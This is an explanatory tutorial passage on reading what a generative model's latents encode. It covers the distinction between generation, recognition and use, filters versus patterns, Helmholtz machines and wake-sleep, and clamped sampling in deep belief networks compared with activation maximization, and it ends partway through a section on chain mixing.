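# Generating samples from a model to see what its high-level latents encode

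## What it means for a latent to encode something

A generative model specifies how hidden variables give rise to observable data. A generative model of handwriting might specify how the identity of a digit and the slant of the pen give rise to the pixels of an image. Researchers call the hidden variables latents because nobody observes them directly. When a neural network learns such a model from examples, its latents come without labels, so someone has to work out what each one stands for. One way is to fix a latent at some value, have the model generate an image, and see what the image shows. *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) lists this among the main advantages of generative models over discriminative ones, which learn only to assign labels to inputs.

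The method is simple to carry out, but it is easy to read too much into its results, largely because "what the latent encodes" can mean several things.

### Latents, levels and the two directions of a model

Suppose someone lying in bed hears cups rattle in the kitchen, probably because the house jumped. Hinton and colleagues use a small model in which the jump has two possible causes, an earthquake and a truck. Adding the cups gives a model with three levels. The rattle is the data, whether the house jumped is a latent one level above it, and the earthquake and the truck are latents one level above that. "High-level" means far from the sense data, so the earthquake is a higher-level latent than the jump.

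The prior is the distribution of a latent before any data arrive. In this model each cause has a prior probability of about 1 in 22,000. The posterior is the distribution after a particular observation. An earthquake on its own gives the house an even chance of jumping, while a jump with no cause is extremely unlikely. Once the person knows that the house jumped, the probability of an earthquake rises to about one half, and so does the probability that a truck hit the house. If the person then looks out and sees a truck embedded in the front wall, the probability of an earthquake drops to about 1 in 11,000, because the truck already accounts for the jump. This effect is called explaining away.

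A down-pass runs the model from latents to data, one level at a time. It samples the causes from their prior, then whether the house jumps given those causes, then whether the cups rattle given the jump. A recognition pass goes the other way, inferring the probable cause from the rattle. In an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it, the decoder performs the down-pass and the encoder performs the recognition pass.

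The two passes often use separate connections. Explaining away makes the exact posterior hard to compute in large networks, so designers commonly add a second set of connections to approximate it. Hinton, in *What kind of a graphical model is the brain?* (2005), pointed out that these recognition connections do not in general have the same values as the generative ones. The inputs that activate a latent can therefore differ somewhat from the data it generates.

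### Three questions in one

The question of what the earthquake latent encodes may be about generation, recognition, or use. Generation is what the model produces when the latent is on. The house jumps about half the time, and the cups rattle. Recognition is which inputs turn the latent on, in this case rattling cups and no truck in sight. Use is what the rest of the system does with the latent. Perhaps the person gets under a table. If the person would also do this for a truck, then nothing downstream depends on which of the two causes it was, however well the model tells them apart.

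For familiar things, the three answers tend to be similar, and "encode" can describe all of them. They can differ even in a model with two latents and two pixels.

### A worked example

Let the data x consist of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, the brightness of a left and a right pixel relative to their averages. Two latents, z₁ and z₂, produce them:

x = z₁·(1, 0) + z₂·(1, 1) + noise

Pixel x₁ is z₁ + z₂ plus noise, and pixel x₂ is z₂ plus noise. The latents z₁ and z₂ each have a standard normal prior (mean 0, variance 1), and the noise on each pixel has variance 0.1.

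When the model generates a picture, raising z₁ by one unit raises x₁ by one unit and leaves x₂ unchanged. Anyone looking at generated pictures would conclude that z₁ encodes the brightness of the left pixel and z₂ the brightness of both.

For recognition, the model has to work back from the pixels. Everything here is linear and Gaussian, so the posterior mean has an exact formula, (AᵀA + 0.1·I)⁻¹Aᵀx, where A is the matrix with columns (1, 0) and (1, 1) and I is the identity matrix. It gives:

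z₁ ≈ 0.84·x₁ − 0.76·x₂

z₂ ≈ 0.08·x₁ + 0.84·x₂

The inferred value of z₁ depends almost as strongly on the right pixel as on the left, even though z₁ cannot affect the right pixel. This is due to explaining away. When both pixels are bright, as in the input (1, 1), the right pixel is evidence for a positive z₂, which also accounts for the bright left pixel, so the inferred z₁ is only 0.08. For the input (0, −1), the left pixel is exactly average, yet the inferred z₁ is 0.76. The dark right pixel implies a negative z₂, which should have darkened the left pixel too. Since the left pixel is not dark, a positive z₁ must have offset the effect of z₂.

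A researcher who knew only which inputs activate z₁ would call it a contrast detector, because it responds most strongly when the left pixel is brighter than the right. Activation maximization, which searches for the input that makes a chosen unit respond most strongly, would confirm that reading. Among inputs of length 1, it returns roughly (0.74, −0.67), in which the right pixel is dark, even though changing z₁ has no effect on the right pixel when the model generates samples. Both descriptions of z₁ are correct, since "contrast" describes what activates it and "left pixel" describes what it changes in the output.

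Suppose we add a readout, a further part of the system that takes the inferred z₂ as its only input. It does not use z₁, so setting z₁ to 5 or −5 leaves the readout unchanged, although pictures generated from z₁ look as clean as before. Across many inputs, however, the inferred values of z₁ and z₂ correlate slightly, at about 0.09, so a study that only correlated z₁ with the readout would find a faint link. Changing z₁ directly while holding z₂ fixed shows that z₁ has no effect on the readout.

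Although z₁ is idle in that nothing downstream uses its value, it helps the model estimate z₂. If z₁ were removed, the best estimate of z₂ would become 0.48·x₁ + 0.48·x₂, and the readout would behave differently.

### Filters and patterns

The gap between generation and recognition arises in analysing brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues gave the standard account of it in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013; published in *NeuroImage* in 2014). They distinguish forward models, which express the data as a function of latents, from backward models, which express latents as a function of the data. In a forward model, each latent has an activation pattern, the strength and sign with which it appears in each measurement channel. In a backward model, each latent has an extraction filter, the weights that recover it from the channels.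 In the worked example, the pattern of z₁ is (1, 0) and its filter is (0.84, −0.76).

Haufe and colleagues open with an example that has the same structure. One channel records a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal, so the best filter is (1, −1), which weights both channels equally strongly. Someone who read these weights as a map of where the signal is would place it partly in the second channel, which contains none of it. In another of their examples, two classes differ only in the first channel, yet the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. They worry that a surgeon might use such a map to decide where to cut.

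A filter has to pick up the signal and cancel everything that overlaps with it, and no one can tell from a single weight which of these it is doing. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) show this in *Learning how to explain neural networks* with the same directions used above, (1, 0) for the signal and (1, 1) for what they call the distractor. When the distractor's direction changes, the filter has to change too, even if the signal's direction stays the same. In the worked example, turning the direction of z₂ from (1, 1) to (1, −1) changes the estimate of z₁ to 0.84·x₁ + 0.76·x₂, although z₁ affects the pixels exactly as it did before.

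In a linear model, the pattern can be recovered from the filter. Haufe and colleagues show that, for a single latent, the covariance between the data and the inferred latent is proportional to the pattern. Here the covariance of the two pixels with the inferred z₁ is exactly (1, 0). So recognition data alone can answer the generation question, but the result is only as good as the backward model that produced the filter. Filter and pattern agree without any conversion when the channels are uncorrelated with one another, but this is almost never true of real brain data.

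The problem seems to occur in deep networks too, even though they are not linear. Kindermans and colleagues tested every neuron in an image classifier called VGG16 and found that a direction learned from the data captured more of the information behind a neuron's output than the neuron's own weights did. In language models, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the weights of probes, which are small classifiers that read something off a network's internal state, with the corresponding patterns. The researchers retrained each probe on different subsets of the questions and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine similarity for the weights was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in another, against 0.99 for the patterns in both, so the weights depended noticeably on which questions the probe was trained on.

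A latent can have a clear pattern and a clear filter and still do nothing downstream, so neither shows that the model uses it. The best evidence that recognition and use can differ in trained networks comes from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a language model's internal activity as thousands of mostly inactive variables, called features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in Google's Gemma 2 that responds to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect on the model's text, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A second feature scored zero on the paper's measure of how well a feature's triggers match the words it promotes, yet amplifying it by the right amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Features like the first are more common in early layers, and features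 like the second in late layers. Few features score high on both this measure and the paper's measure of effect on output.

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 70.7% of the features with reliable descriptions of both triggers and effects differed in meaning between the two. Their example is a feature that responds to cats and promotes words like "cute". Language models did most of the scoring, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but judging error is unlikely to explain a majority. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that descriptions drawn only from a feature's triggers miss its causal effect, and that descriptions combining triggers and effects did best on tests of both.

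### What a generated image shows

Hinton and colleagues trained a network to model handwritten digits. They could let its top layers run with no image coming in, and occasionally perform a down-pass to generate an image from the high-level state. They described this as looking into the network's mind, and they meant it literally. On their account, a mental state is the state of a hypothetical external world in which the internal representation would be accurate perception, and the generated image is a picture of that world. Hinton gives the same definition more bluntly in a 2005 paper, writing that his use of the word "mind" "is not metaphorical".

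One advantage of this account is that it describes a network's state in terms anyone can inspect. The top layer of the digit network has 2,000 units that are each on or off, and a list of which ones are on would mean nothing to an outsider. The account instead describes what the world would have to look like for that list to be correct. It also covers states that no input caused, since a state can have conditions under which it would be accurate even when nothing presented to the network meets them. One can accept this account of what the state represents and still doubt that a digit model has a mind.

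Of the three questions, the generated image answers only the one about generation, because it depends only on the generative connections. In the two-pixel model, the state z₁ = 2, z₂ = 0 would be accurate in a world that looks, apart from noise, like the picture (2, 0). Given that picture, however, the model infers z₁ ≈ 1.68 and z₂ ≈ 0.15, because the prior pulls its estimates towards zero. The world in which the state would be accurate is therefore close to the world that would cause it here, but not identical. The two can differ more in a network whose recognition connections have their own weights, as the digit network's do after the final stage of training, so researchers run round-trip tests, which decode a latent and then encode the result. The image also doesn't show what other parts of the system would do when it reached that state.

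This account also leaves open what a single latent encodes, because it applies only to whole high-level states. Fixing z₁ at 2 does not determine a single world, since z₂ can still vary according to its prior. The resulting pictures average (2, 0), but the right pixel varies with a standard deviation of about 1. Someone who looked at only one picture might attribute a bright right pixel to z₁ when it came from z₂.

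This is why the procedure has several steps, and why their order matters. An investigator first samples with nothing held fixed, to learn what the model generates. The investigator then clamps one unit or label, holding it at a chosen value while sampling the rest. Next, the investigator varies a single latent with the others fixed, and works out how much of each image is due to that latent and how much to other levels. These steps all concern generation. To test the resulting interpretation, the investigator runs the samples back through the recognition pass, changes the latent inside the working system to see what else changes, and checks whether people who have studied the samples can predict anything about the model.

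## Sampling with nothing held fixed: the dreams of the Helmholtz machine

When no unit is clamped and there is no input, a generative model samples from the distribution defined by its weights. Some networks need a long run of Gibbs sampling to produce one such sample, but a Helmholtz machine needs only a single top-down pass, which makes it a good place to start.

Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton, Radford Neal and Richard Zemel introduced the Helmholtz machine in 1995. It is named after the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz. Its learning procedure minimises a quantity with the same form as the Helmholtz free energy, and Helmholtz also held that perception uses a generative model.

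### Two sets of weights

A Helmholtz machine has layers of units, each either on (1) or off (0). The bottom layer holds the data, such as the pixels of a black-and-white image, and the layers above it hold latents. Each unit adds up the weights on its connections from the units that are on, adds its own bias, and applies the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) to the total to get its probability of being on. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 3 gives about 0.95.

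Generative weights run downward between neighbouring layers, and separate recognition weights run upward. A down-pass starts with the top units, which turn on with probabilities that depend only on their biases. Researchers call the resulting image a fantasy or a dream. Each fantasy is an exact, independent sample from the distribution that the generative weights define.

Frey, Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *A simple algorithm that discovers efficient perceptual codes*, give an example small enough to work out in full. One latent, on half the time, controls two pixels. When it is on, the left pixel comes on with probability 0.5 and the right with probability 0.75. When it is off, the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.5. Free sampling then produces the four possible images at these rates:

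| Image (left, right) | With latent on | With latent off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 18.75% | 6.25% | 25% |
| (0, 1) | 18.75% | 18.75% | 37.5% |
| (1, 0) | 6.25% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| (0, 0) | 6.25% | 18.75% | 25% |

### How wake-sleep trains the machine

Training would be easy if the correct state of every latent were known for every image, but nobody has those states. Frey and colleagues explain how two programs can get around this. A graphics program draws images from given representations, and the resulting pairs of images and representations can train a vision program. A vision program that recovers representations from real images can in turn train a graphics program. Their "leap of faith" is to start with two poor programs and let them train each other.

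Hinton, Dayan and colleagues (1995), in *The wake-sleep algorithm for unsupervised neural networks*, built the method on this idea. The wake phase begins with a real image. The recognition weights drive the network upward until every latent has a state. The algorithm then works out how probable the generative weights would have made each of those states, and changes the weight from unit k to unit j in the layer below by

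ε · s_k · (s_j − p_j)

Here s_k and s_j are the two states, p_j is the generative probability that j comes on, and ε is a small learning rate. Suppose both units are on, p_j is 0.3 and ε is 0.01. The weight rises by 0.007, so j becomes more likely to come on the next time k does. If j had been off, the weight would have fallen by 0.003. If k is off, the weight doesn't change. This phase changes only the generative weights.

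In the sleep phase the recognition weights stop driving the network, and a down-pass produces a fantasy. The latents that produced the fantasy are known, so they provide the correct answers that real images lack. The algorithm changes the recognition weight from unit j up to unit k by ε · s_j · (s_k − q_k), where q_k is the probability that the recognition weights would have turned k on. Both rules are local, meaning they use only information available at the two ends of the connection.

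The two phases are meant to describe the data in as few bits as possible. An event of probability p takes −log₂ p bits to describe. In the two-pixel example, one can describe the image (1, 0) by giving the latent's state, which takes 1 bit, and then the pixels, which take 3 bits whichever state the latent is in. That makes 4 bits, although an image with probability 1/8 should need only 3. Frey and colleagues recover the extra bit by letting the sender use the choice between the two descriptions to transmit one bit of another message. The number of bits left after subtracting those recovered is the free energy. It equals −log₂ of the probability the model gives the image, plus a penalty for the difference between the recognition distribution and the true posterior. The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only when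 they are identical. If recognition always chose "on" for the image (1, 0), the penalty would be the full extra bit.

This penalty affects which latents the machine learns. The recognition weights turn on each unit in a layer independently of the others, given the layer below, so they cannot represent explaining away. The wake phase lowers the whole loss, including the penalty, so it tends to favour the generative model whose latents are easier for the recognition weights to infer when two models fit an image equally well.

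### Bars and digits

Hinton and colleagues first tested the algorithm on 4 × 4 images of bars, whose true distribution they knew. The program that made the images first chose between vertical and horizontal, then decided for each bar of that orientation whether to draw it. They trained a network on two million of these images. It had 16 pixel units, 8 latents above them and 1 latent at the top. After training, the distribution of its fantasies almost exactly matched the real one, with a divergence of 0.10 bits. The recognition penalty was 0.08 bits. Each of the eight middle latents came to represent one bar.

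That tidy result depended on the researchers forcing the generative weights to the pixels to be positive, so that a latent could add a bar but never remove one. When they allowed negative weights, the algorithm still found the correct distribution, "but in a much more complicated way", and it needed more units in the top layer. So two machines can produce the same fantasies from latents that encode quite different things.

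Frey and colleagues found that removing the constraints also worsened the fit on a harder version of the problem. They used 16 × 16 images with 16 possible bars in each orientation. For each image they chose one orientation, drew each of its bars with probability 0.25, and turned on a quarter of the remaining pixels as noise. With positive weights and carefully chosen starting values and learning rates, a network with 36 middle latents and 4 top latents used 32 of the middle latents for the 32 bars and one top latent for orientation, and its free energy reached the optimum of 170 bits. Without these measures, after five million training steps, the network had not separated horizontal from vertical bars, some of its latents erased bars that others had drawn, and its free energy was 190 bits.

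Hinton and colleagues had no known answer to compare with when they modelled handwritten digits. They reduced digits from US Postal Service data to 8 × 8 black-and-white images and trained ten networks, one per digit, each for 500 passes through 700 examples. Each network had 64 pixel units and latent layers of 16, 16 and 4 units. The paper shows 24 real examples of each digit beside 24 fantasies from the matching network, and the researchers judged the two sets "very similar".

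They made that judgement by eye, but they also took measurements. To classify a new digit, they picked the network that described it in the fewest bits. This gave 4.8% errors, against 6.7% for nearest-neighbour matching and 5.6% for a conventionally trained network whose size and training time they had tuned on the test data. The networks needed 33.8 bits on average to describe a test image, including 3.3 to specify which network was used. A code based only on how often each pixel is on needed 59.0 bits. A single network trained on all ten digits, with latent layers of 32, 32 and 16 units, needed 37.3 bits.

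However, the printed fantasies show little about what individual latents encode. Each digit had its own network, so no latent had to encode the digit's identity, and a page of convincing 3s does not show how the 36 latents in the "3" network divide up slant, thickness and other features.

### What free samples reveal

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, in their lecture slides *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, describe free sampling as a way to see "what kinds of data the network believes in". The samples show which images the whole model gives high probability, and how often each comes up. They are most informative when counted. Kirby (2006), in *A Tutorial on Helmholtz Machines*, trained a small machine on 12 patterns of bars in 3 × 3 images, with vertical bars twice as common as horizontal ones. He then drew 100,000 free samples, or dreams. All 12 patterns appeared and made up 88%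 of the dreams. Vertical patterns accounted for 60% of dreams, compared with 67% of the training distribution.

One wrong pattern, a full bottom row with a single extra pixel above its centre, made up 4.1% of dreams, about as many as some of the real horizontal patterns. Free sampling can reveal this kind of fault that a single score would not show, but a small sample can still miss it. At that rate, a panel of 24 dreams, the number that Hinton and colleagues printed for each digit, would contain no example of it about 36% of the time.

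Free samples do not show what each latent does. In the two-pixel example, the image (1, 0) appears equally often with the latent on and with it off, so it gives no information about the latent's state. The image (1, 1) favors one state over the other by only three to one.

Good samples don't even guarantee that a model has latents. *Does the Wake-sleep Algorithm Produce Good Density Estimators?* (Frey, Hinton and Dayan) compared the Helmholtz machine with a network that has no hidden units, in which each pixel depends directly on other pixels. The network without latents did better on handwritten digits, at 35.9 bits per test image against 39.1. The Helmholtz machine did better on artificial data from a network with 20 latents, at 65.2 bits against 67.8. A model can therefore give digits high probability without containing anything that corresponds to a loop or a stroke.

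A down-pass records every latent's state, so an investigator might sort the dreams by whether a particular latent was on. This works well for a latent in the top layer, because the top units are independent of one another and nothing above them could account for the difference. In lower layers, it mixes a latent's own effect with the effect of whatever turned it on. For example, if a machine has learned the 16 × 16 bars perfectly, then in the dreams where the latent for one vertical bar is on, every other vertical bar appears 25% of the time, twice its usual rate of 12.5%, and horizontal bars never appear. An investigator might conclude from these images that the latent encodes verticality in general, although the orientation latent above it encodes that. To separate the two effects, the investigator has to set the latent directly instead of selecting dreams in which it came on.

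### What the sleep phase gets wrong

A fantasy is always a correct sample from the current generative weights. The recognition weights are less reliable because they learn only from fantasies, which rarely resemble the data early in training. Kirby's machine started with every weight at zero, so it generated all 512 possible 3 × 3 patterns equally often. Only 12 of these were in the data, so about 98% of the first fantasies trained the recognition weights on patterns that never appear in the wake phase. The mismatch shrinks as the fantasies improve, but it persists if the model never fits the data well.

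The other fault is in the objective. KL divergence is not symmetric, because it averages the log ratio of two distributions, weighted by the probabilities of the first. The free energy contains KL(Q‖P), where Q is the recognition distribution and P the true posterior, but the sleep phase minimises KL(P‖Q).

In the jumping house example, "truck only" and "earthquake only" are about equally likely after a jump, while "both" and "neither" each have a probability of only about 0.0001. The recognition weights must give each cause its own independent probability. KL(P‖Q) is very large when Q nearly rules out anything likely under P, so minimizing it gives each cause a probability of 0.5. That puts a quarter of the probability on "both" and another quarter on "neither", two nearly impossible outcomes. KL(Q‖P), which appears in the free energy, is about 5.1 bits for this answer but only 1 bit for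 always answering "truck only". Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues call this error mode averaging and recommend picking a single explanation.

Mode averaging can affect the dreams through the wake phase, because the generative weights learn from the states that recognition assigns to real images. If recognition assigned "neither" to a quarter of real jumps, the generative weights would learn that houses sometimes jump when neither cause is active. The dreams might still contain about the right number of jumps, but with the wrong latents producing them.

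The mismatch between the two objectives does more harm in some cases than in others. In their work on bars, Frey and colleagues report that the objectives have very similar gradients while the units' probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. In extensive simulations without large weights, they found that the sleep phase almost always reduced the free energy. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* (2023) notes that the two divergences share a global minimum, if one exists, and are nearly equivalent close to it. However, *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) notes that wake-sleep is not guaranteed to converge to a maximum of the likelihood.

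One remedy is a better recognition model. In *Varieties of Helmholtz Machine*, Dayan and Hinton tried adding a "dangling unit", a latent that takes part in recognition but has no generative connection to the layer below. In their example, two rare causes can each explain an observation, and the dangling unit chooses randomly between them, so that recognition turns on one cause at a time. The unit's state never affects the images in free samples, so they can't show what it does. One can see its role by running the recognition weights several times on the same image and checking which cause turns on each time.

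Recent work on amortized Bayesian inference keeps only the sleep phase. Researchers write a simulator, draw pairs of latents and data from it, and train a network to recover the latents from the data. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026) uses an objective of the same form as the sleep phase's and extends it so that one network can serve many different models. *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025) uses recognition networks called coupling flows, which can represent distributions far more complicated than a set of independent probabilities. A recognition network flexible enough to match the true posterior does not have to average over explanations, so the direction of the divergence no longer matters. Because the simulator is fixed, there is also no early period of training on samples from a poor model. But the network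 still trains only on simulated data, which does not prepare it for real observations that fall outside what the simulator produces.

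## Holding one unit on and sampling: deep belief networks

In a Helmholtz machine the top units are independent, so an investigator can set one and generate a sample with a single down-pass. In a deep belief network, the connections between the top two layers run in both directions, so turning one unit on changes how likely the others are to be on. The investigator has to let the other units adjust before producing an image.

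### The 2006 digit network

Hinton and colleagues trained the best-known deep belief network on MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. It has 784 pixel units, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, with layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 latents above them. Ten label units, one per digit, sit beside the upper layer of 500 and also connect to the 2,000 top latents. The generative connections run one way from the upper layer of 500 down to the pixels, as in a Helmholtz machine.

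The 2,000 top units and the 510 units below them form a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM). An RBM has two layers, with connections between the layers but none within either, and each connection has a single weight that works in both directions. The machine gives every joint state of its lower layer v and upper layer h the probability

p(v, h) = (1/Z) · exp(Σ vᵢwᵢⱼhⱼ + Σ bᵢvᵢ + Σ cⱼhⱼ)

Here wᵢⱼ are the weights, bᵢ and cⱼ are the biases, and Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. With thousands of units, computing Z or sampling directly is infeasible. But given the state of one layer, the units in the other are independent, and each turns on with probability equal to the logistic function of its total input. Gibbs sampling therefore alternates between drawing the whole upper layer given the lower one and drawing the whole lower layer given the upper one. Each pair of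 draws is one iteration, and the sequence of states is a chain. After enough iterations, the chain's states follow the RBM's distribution, whatever its starting state.

The top units are exactly independent given the layer below, so explaining away does not arise between them. Hinton and colleagues used this independence to train the network from the bottom up. They treated each pair of neighbouring layers as an RBM and used the activities of one layer as data for the next, adding the labels at the top. After this stage of training, the network misclassified 2.49% of the test images.

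They then adjusted all the weights together with a variant of wake-sleep in which each dream starts from a real image. An up-pass sets the top-level state, a few iterations of Gibbs sampling alter it, and a down-pass turns the result into an image. This reduces both problems with the ordinary sleep phase, because the dreams stay close to the data and the recognition weights are under less pressure to average over different explanations.

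The finished network made 1.25% errors on the 10,000 test images. On the same task, with no built-in knowledge of image geometry, a support vector machine made 1.4% and the best conventionally trained neural network 1.51%. To classify an image, the researchers ran an up-pass to set the upper 500-unit layer, tried each label in turn, and picked the one that the top-level RBM made most probable. These error rates measure recognition, while clamping a label uses the same RBM in the other direction, from label to image.

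### Clamping a label

To see what the network generates for the label "2", the investigator fixes that label unit on and the other nine off. Each iteration samples the 2,000 top units given the upper 500 units and the label, then samples the upper 500 given the 2,000. After many iterations, the investigator makes one pass down from the current state of the upper 500, through the lower 500, to the pixels. One pass is enough because the lower layers have no influence on the top two. The resulting image is a sample from p(x | label = 2), the model's distribution over images of a 2.

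Hinton and colleagues displayed the results in two ways. One display has a row of ten images for each label, with 1,000 iterations of the sampling chain between consecutive images. Successive states of the chain resemble each other, so images from ten successive iterations would look nearly identical.

The other display shows a chain settling from a random image in which each pixel is on with probability 0.5. An up-pass turns this image into a starting state for the top two layers, and the label stays clamped from then on. The researchers made one down-pass immediately and another after every 20 iterations, so the ten images in a row cover 180 iterations.

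They describe the top-level RBM as a landscape in which probable states lie low and the digits form long ravines. A chain can drift along the floor of a ravine, changing the digit while keeping it plausible, but it seldom climbs the sides. Clamping a label favours some ravines over others, and a chain that starts from noise has to find one of them. The University of Toronto's *Explanation of the digit movies* covers three films of this process, which start from random states of the top units and show a down-pass every 3 iterations. It warns that the films' 300 iterations are "not quite long enough" for the model to find the right ravine every time. An odd image at the end of a row that covers only 180 iterations may therefore come from a chain that has not settled, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to what the network has learned about the label.

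Clamping a label unit shows whether the network has learned to associate the label with the images researchers paired with it during training. Interpreting a hidden unit is harder because nobody knows in advance what it encodes.

### Clamping one hidden unit

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, applied the procedure to single hidden units. They trained deep belief networks with three latent layers, without labels, on two sets of images: 2.5 million distorted MNIST digits and 100,000 patches of natural photographs, each patch 12 × 12 pixels.

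To examine a unit in the second layer, they ignored the third layer and treated the first two as the top of a smaller network. They clamped the chosen unit on, left every other unit free, and ran Gibbs sampling between the two layers from a random start, with a down-pass every 100 iterations. They then displayed either a row of the samples or the average of many. The samples describe the unit in this smaller network, but in the full network the third layer also influences which second-layer states are likely, so somewhat different units might be active alongside it.

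Clamping a unit also affects the other units in its layer, because it changes the layer below, which in turn changes them. This continues until the whole state is one in which the clamped unit tends to be on. The resulting images have the same distribution as the free samples in which the unit happened to come on, so clamping only saves the investigator from waiting for such samples. In an RBM that had learned the bars images, clamping the latent for one vertical bar would therefore produce images with extra vertical bars, just as sorting the Helmholtz machine's dreams did.

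In the networks trained on photographs, all the samples for a given unit showed roughly the same pattern. In the digit network, each unit's samples formed one or two modes, meaning clusters of similar images with few in between. The average of a unit's samples looked like a digit or like two digits superimposed. A superimposed average is a poor summary because the model would almost never generate an image like it.

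### Maximizing images and weighted sums of filters

Erhan and colleagues compared the samples with two other pictures of the same units. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) credits them with introducing one of these, activation maximization. They started with an image of random pixels and computed how the unit's total input would change with each pixel. They then moved the image a small step in the direction that raised this input most, rescaled it to the average length of the training images, and repeated the process until the activation stopped rising. They ran this search from nine random starts for each unit and kept the best result. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same image.

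Lee, Ekanadham and Ng published the other method in 2008. It adds up the filters, or input weights, of the first-layer units that connect most strongly to the chosen unit, multiplying each filter by its unit's connection weight, and it needs no search. Erhan and colleagues used 100 filters per unit, a number they chose by eye.

These two methods are close relatives. Suppose a second-layer unit has weight v_k to first-layer unit k, whose filter is W_k and whose activity, between 0 and 1, is s_k. The direction that raises the second-layer unit's input fastest is

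Σ v_k · s_k(1 − s_k) · W_k

If every s_k is near 0.5, each factor s_k(1 − s_k) is about 0.25, so the direction is about the same as that of the weighted sum of filters. If a unit has an activity of 0.99, its factor is about 0.01, so its filter counts about 25 times less. Activation maximization recalculates these factors after every step, whereas the weighted sum leaves them out.

The researchers compared the averaged samples, maximizing images and weighted sums for 36 second-layer units of the digit network and 144 of the photograph network. In the digit network, the averaged samples nearly always had the shape of a digit. The maximizing images looked more like parts of digits, with sharper patterns, and the weighted sums seemed to show only some of what the maximizing images showed. The researchers suggested that the parts might describe what a unit does more accurately, because a sampled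 digit also reflects all the other units that helped to produce it.

Erhan and colleagues had no objective measure for the comparison and judged it by eye. Both main methods also failed when the image patches grew from 12 × 12 to 20 × 20. Activation maximization no longer gave consistent results from different starting points, and the clamped samples had so many modes that their average was meaningless. They thought the methods might have worked earlier only because small patches and digits are simple to model.

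Later work weakens the finding that a unit has one preferred image. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) criticizes activation maximization for requiring careful initialization and giving no information about a unit's invariances, the changes to an image that leave the unit's response the same. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) reports that even fairly low-level units in VGG-19, an image classifier, have a remarkable degree of invariance that repeated searches from random starts do not reveal. Nine searches can end at the same image while many different images activate the unit almost as strongly. A row of clamped samples has the advantage of showing some of the variation that the unit tolerates.

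### Typical images and distinctive images

The difference between whole digits and parts of digits follows from Bayes' rule. For a unit h and an image x,

p(h = 1 | x) = p(x | h = 1) · p(h = 1) / p(x)

The left side is the probability that the unit is on given the image, and activation maximization searches for the image that makes this largest. Since p(h = 1) is the same for every image, this is the image with the largest ratio of p(x | h = 1) to p(x), so the search favors images that are much more common when the unit is on than in general. Clamped sampling draws from p(x | h = 1), so it shows images that are common when the unit is on, including those that are common anyway.

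Suppose a model generates only two types of picture. Type A makes up 90% of its free samples, and the unit is on in 10% of them. Type B makes up the other 10%, and the unit is on in 80% of them. The unit is then on in 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 17% of all samples, and type A accounts for 9 of those 17 percentage points.

| Picture | Share of free samples | Chance of turning the unit on | Share of clamped samples |
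|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 53% |
| B | 10% | 80% | 47% |

Someone looking only at the clamped samples would see slightly more of A than B and might conclude that the unit encodes A, or both equally. Activation maximization would return B, which is eight times as likely as A to turn the unit on. Both results are correct, because most of the images that contain this unit's contribution are of type A, but the unit being on is still much better evidence for B.

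The investigator can correct for this within the generative model by comparing the clamped samples with free ones. Type B rises from 10% of free samples to 47% of clamped ones, while A falls from 90% to 53%. Comparing samples with the unit clamped on and clamped off gives a sharper contrast, because only 2.4% of the clamped-off samples are type B. The same correction works for average images. The average clamped image minus the average free image is 0.37 · (B − A), so the pixels common to both types cancel out. This difference is proportional to the covariance between the pixels and the unit, which Haufe and colleagues used to recover a pattern from a filter.

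The same reasoning explains why the samples are whole digits. A network trained on digits gives almost no probability to anything else, so nearly every sample is a digit, whichever unit is on. If a unit stands for a short diagonal stroke, holding it on produces complete 7s, 2s and 4s that include the stroke. Dividing by p(x) removes complete digits' advantage, so the search can return the stroke alone.

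Activation maximization can also return images that the model would almost never produce. Suppose a third type, C, makes up one in a million free samples and turns the unit on 99% of the time. Activation maximization ranks C above B, yet C would appear in about 6 of every million clamped samples. Erhan and colleagues let their search use pixel values outside the range found in real digits, because restricting them to that range gave worse results.

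Erhan and colleagues also worked out when the two methods should agree. If the images that occur with the unit on are concentrated closely enough around one image, compared with the spread of images in general, the average of the samples and the maximizing image will both be near that image. A unit that turns on for one image in five, along with hundreds of other units, is unlikely to meet this condition. The result also applies to the exact posterior, while the search maximizes the activity computed in the network's recognition pass, which only approximates the posterior in the higher layers.

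Neither method shows which part of an image matters. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* gives the example of a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch and might depend on either the bird or the branch. If a model nearly always generates the two together, clamped samples will leave the same ambiguity. The investigator has to find or make samples that contain one without the other.

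### When the chain gets stuck

This method assumes that the clamped samples follow p(x | h = 1). Erhan and colleagues warned that this depends on the chain mixing well, meaning it moves among all the probable states in a reasonable time, and that it does not always do so.

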